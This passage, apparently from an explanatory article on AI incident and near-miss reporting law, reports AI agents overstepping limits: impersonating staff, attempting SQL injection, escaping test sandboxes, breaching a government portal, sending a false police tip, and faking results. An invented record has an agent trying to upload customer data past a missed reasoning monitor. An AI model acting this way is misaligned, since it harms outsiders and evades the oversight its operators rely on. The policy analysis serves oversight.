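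Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay. Most of it came before Anthropic detected the tip, so a legal deadline that starts at discovery would have covered only the last week or two.

Other companies disclosed incidents less readily. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and sent the notice to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

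The closest thing to a public near-miss report came from two small organisations in November. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. They probed for hidden pages, impersonated Epoch staff and attempted an SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a site's input to try to make the site run them. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, they worked out that it was a copy and twice found their way back to the real site.

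Nobody was harmed, and no regulator required a report. Both organisations published accounts on the same day. Trajectory's account described a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers get consent beforehand, monitor their agents during the test and report fully afterwards.

Neely says both sides were this open because each was certain the other would publish. That pressure exists only when an agent's action reaches an outsider who notices it. If a filter stops the electricity supplier's agent from sending an email, nobody outside the company will see the attempt.

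### Proposals to widen reporting

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, recommends making near-miss reports compulsory and extending the rules to training, testing and internal use, which would cover the signals of May and June. Developers would have to preserve specified data so that investigators could reconstruct what an agent did. They would also have to make it easier to trace an agent to its operator. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious near-misses. Developers would then have to plan repairs, and somebody would check that they had made them.

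METR proposes that developers log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that the researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete traces, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without some of that data to find out what caused the behaviour. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, so it suits a few serious cases. It could have tested OpenAI's belief that training had taught its agents to use improvised channels.

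Companies will apparently share such cases with an outsider they trust. METR's May 2026 review of four developers documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions, for example by faking results or escaping a test environment. The developers had given METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information.

Most proposals cover the companies that build advanced models, but the electricity supplier only uses one. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo from Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reports should come from the whole supply chain. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model, and the developer can't observe what happens. Matias and Zhang would base the rules on an agent's autonomy, tools and setting rather than the computing power used to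 train its model. They also want common standards for reports and infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

### The case against wide reporting

The most immediate problem is volume. If 1% of Uber's 200,000-plus daily agent sessions contained an unchecked success, it would have at least 2,000 near-misses a day, or about 60,000 a month, around six times as many as the reports NASA receives from all of American aviation. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes the same trade-off in cybersecurity, where a narrow definition misses attacks, a wide one creates unnecessary work and a complicated one delays the response.

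A regulator could require full reports only when luck or a single remaining safeguard prevented serious harm, and totals for everything else. The nuclear regulator already screens out most event reports before its detailed analysis. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that the method of sorting incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

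Legal exposure is a harder problem. A candid report explains what failed and when staff knew, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. California and New York exempt reports from public-records requests, but neither state's reporting section grants immunity, and New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general. GovAI recommends piloting a safe harbour, which would protect companies that report early and candidly.

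A safe harbour could also protect negligent companies. Aviation's test is whether the violation was inadvertent, which would exclude most attempts by agents. The test should instead be what the company did, so that protection could lapse, for instance, if it had already seen the same behaviour and done nothing. OpenAI could then have reported the late-May sighting safely but could not have claimed protection in July for a breach by agents using the same kind of route.

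Another objection to public reporting concerns security. OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in package-store software, and a public account of such a flaw helps attackers until the software's maker repairs it. But keeping the whole report secret would leave other users of the software exposed. Reporters can tell the maker first, warn others that agents are using package stores to get online, and publish the exact method after the repair.

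Reporting duties can discourage companies from looking for incidents. California's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and New York's when it learns enough to suspect one, so a company that never searches its traces never misses a deadline. Anthropic found its January break-in only because it went back through old runs, and a company that had not done so would have had nothing to disclose. Matias and Zhang likewise argue that New York's law gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. Reporting laws therefore also need to require companies to search for incidents. Companies should also report how many runs they searched, so that 50 near-misses in a million runs do not look worse than two in a thousand.

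### A sample record

The invented record below comes from the electricity supplier. Its agent was compiling meter readings when the internal drive filled up.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Rule in force | Customer data must not leave the company's network. Attempts count as near-misses. |
| 2. Type | Blocked attempt, twice in one run |
| 3. Agent and task | Model name and version. The supplier told it to save September's readings to an internal drive. Nobody asked it to send anything out. |
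| 4. What the agent did | Step 38: wrote that the drive was full and that it would use a public file-sharing site. Step 41: tried to upload 2,300 customers' readings. Step 43: tried another site. Step 44: reported the failure and stopped. |
| 5. What stopped it | A filter against data leaks blocked both uploads. No other safeguard stood in the way. |
| 6. How close it came | The agent attempted an outside upload in 13 of 20 replays from step 37. |
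| 7. Warning | The first sign came three steps before the first attempt. The monitor that reads the agent's reasoning raised no alert. |
| 8. Dates | Occurred and detected: 14 October. Reviewed: 15 October. Shared: 19 October. |
| 9. Search | Staff searched all 1,240 runs of this task since 1 September and found two more with similar attempts. |
| 10. Response | The supplier enlarged the drive and told the agent to stop and report if storage runs out. In 60 new replays with a full drive, it made no outside upload attempt. |

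Readers need to consider fields 6 and 9 together. The agent attempted an upload in 65% of replays but in only three of 1,240 real runs, or 0.24%. The figures are compatible if the drive was full in only four or five of those runs. Someone might think the agent was safe after seeing only the real runs, or shut down a task that rarely goes wrong after seeing only the replays. Wei and Heim list estimating risks for insurance policies as one use of incident data, and an insurer would want both figures.

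The 60 clean replays are good evidence that the new instruction works, but the true failure rate could still be about 5%. Field 7 gives the supplier something else to fix, since a monitor that recognised the plan at step 38 could have stopped the agent before it relied on the filter.

California's four-item form has no specific place for the safeguard that worked, the replays or the extent of the search. The supplier would not have to file the form anyway, because the laws in California and New York apply to developers of advanced models, not their customers. The October federal practices may also apply to organisations that deploy highly capable agents, so the supplier could share the record voluntarily. It could leave out the names of the file-sharing sites, but it should keep the model's name and version, because other companies that use the same model need to know that a full drive can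 lead it to send data outside the company.
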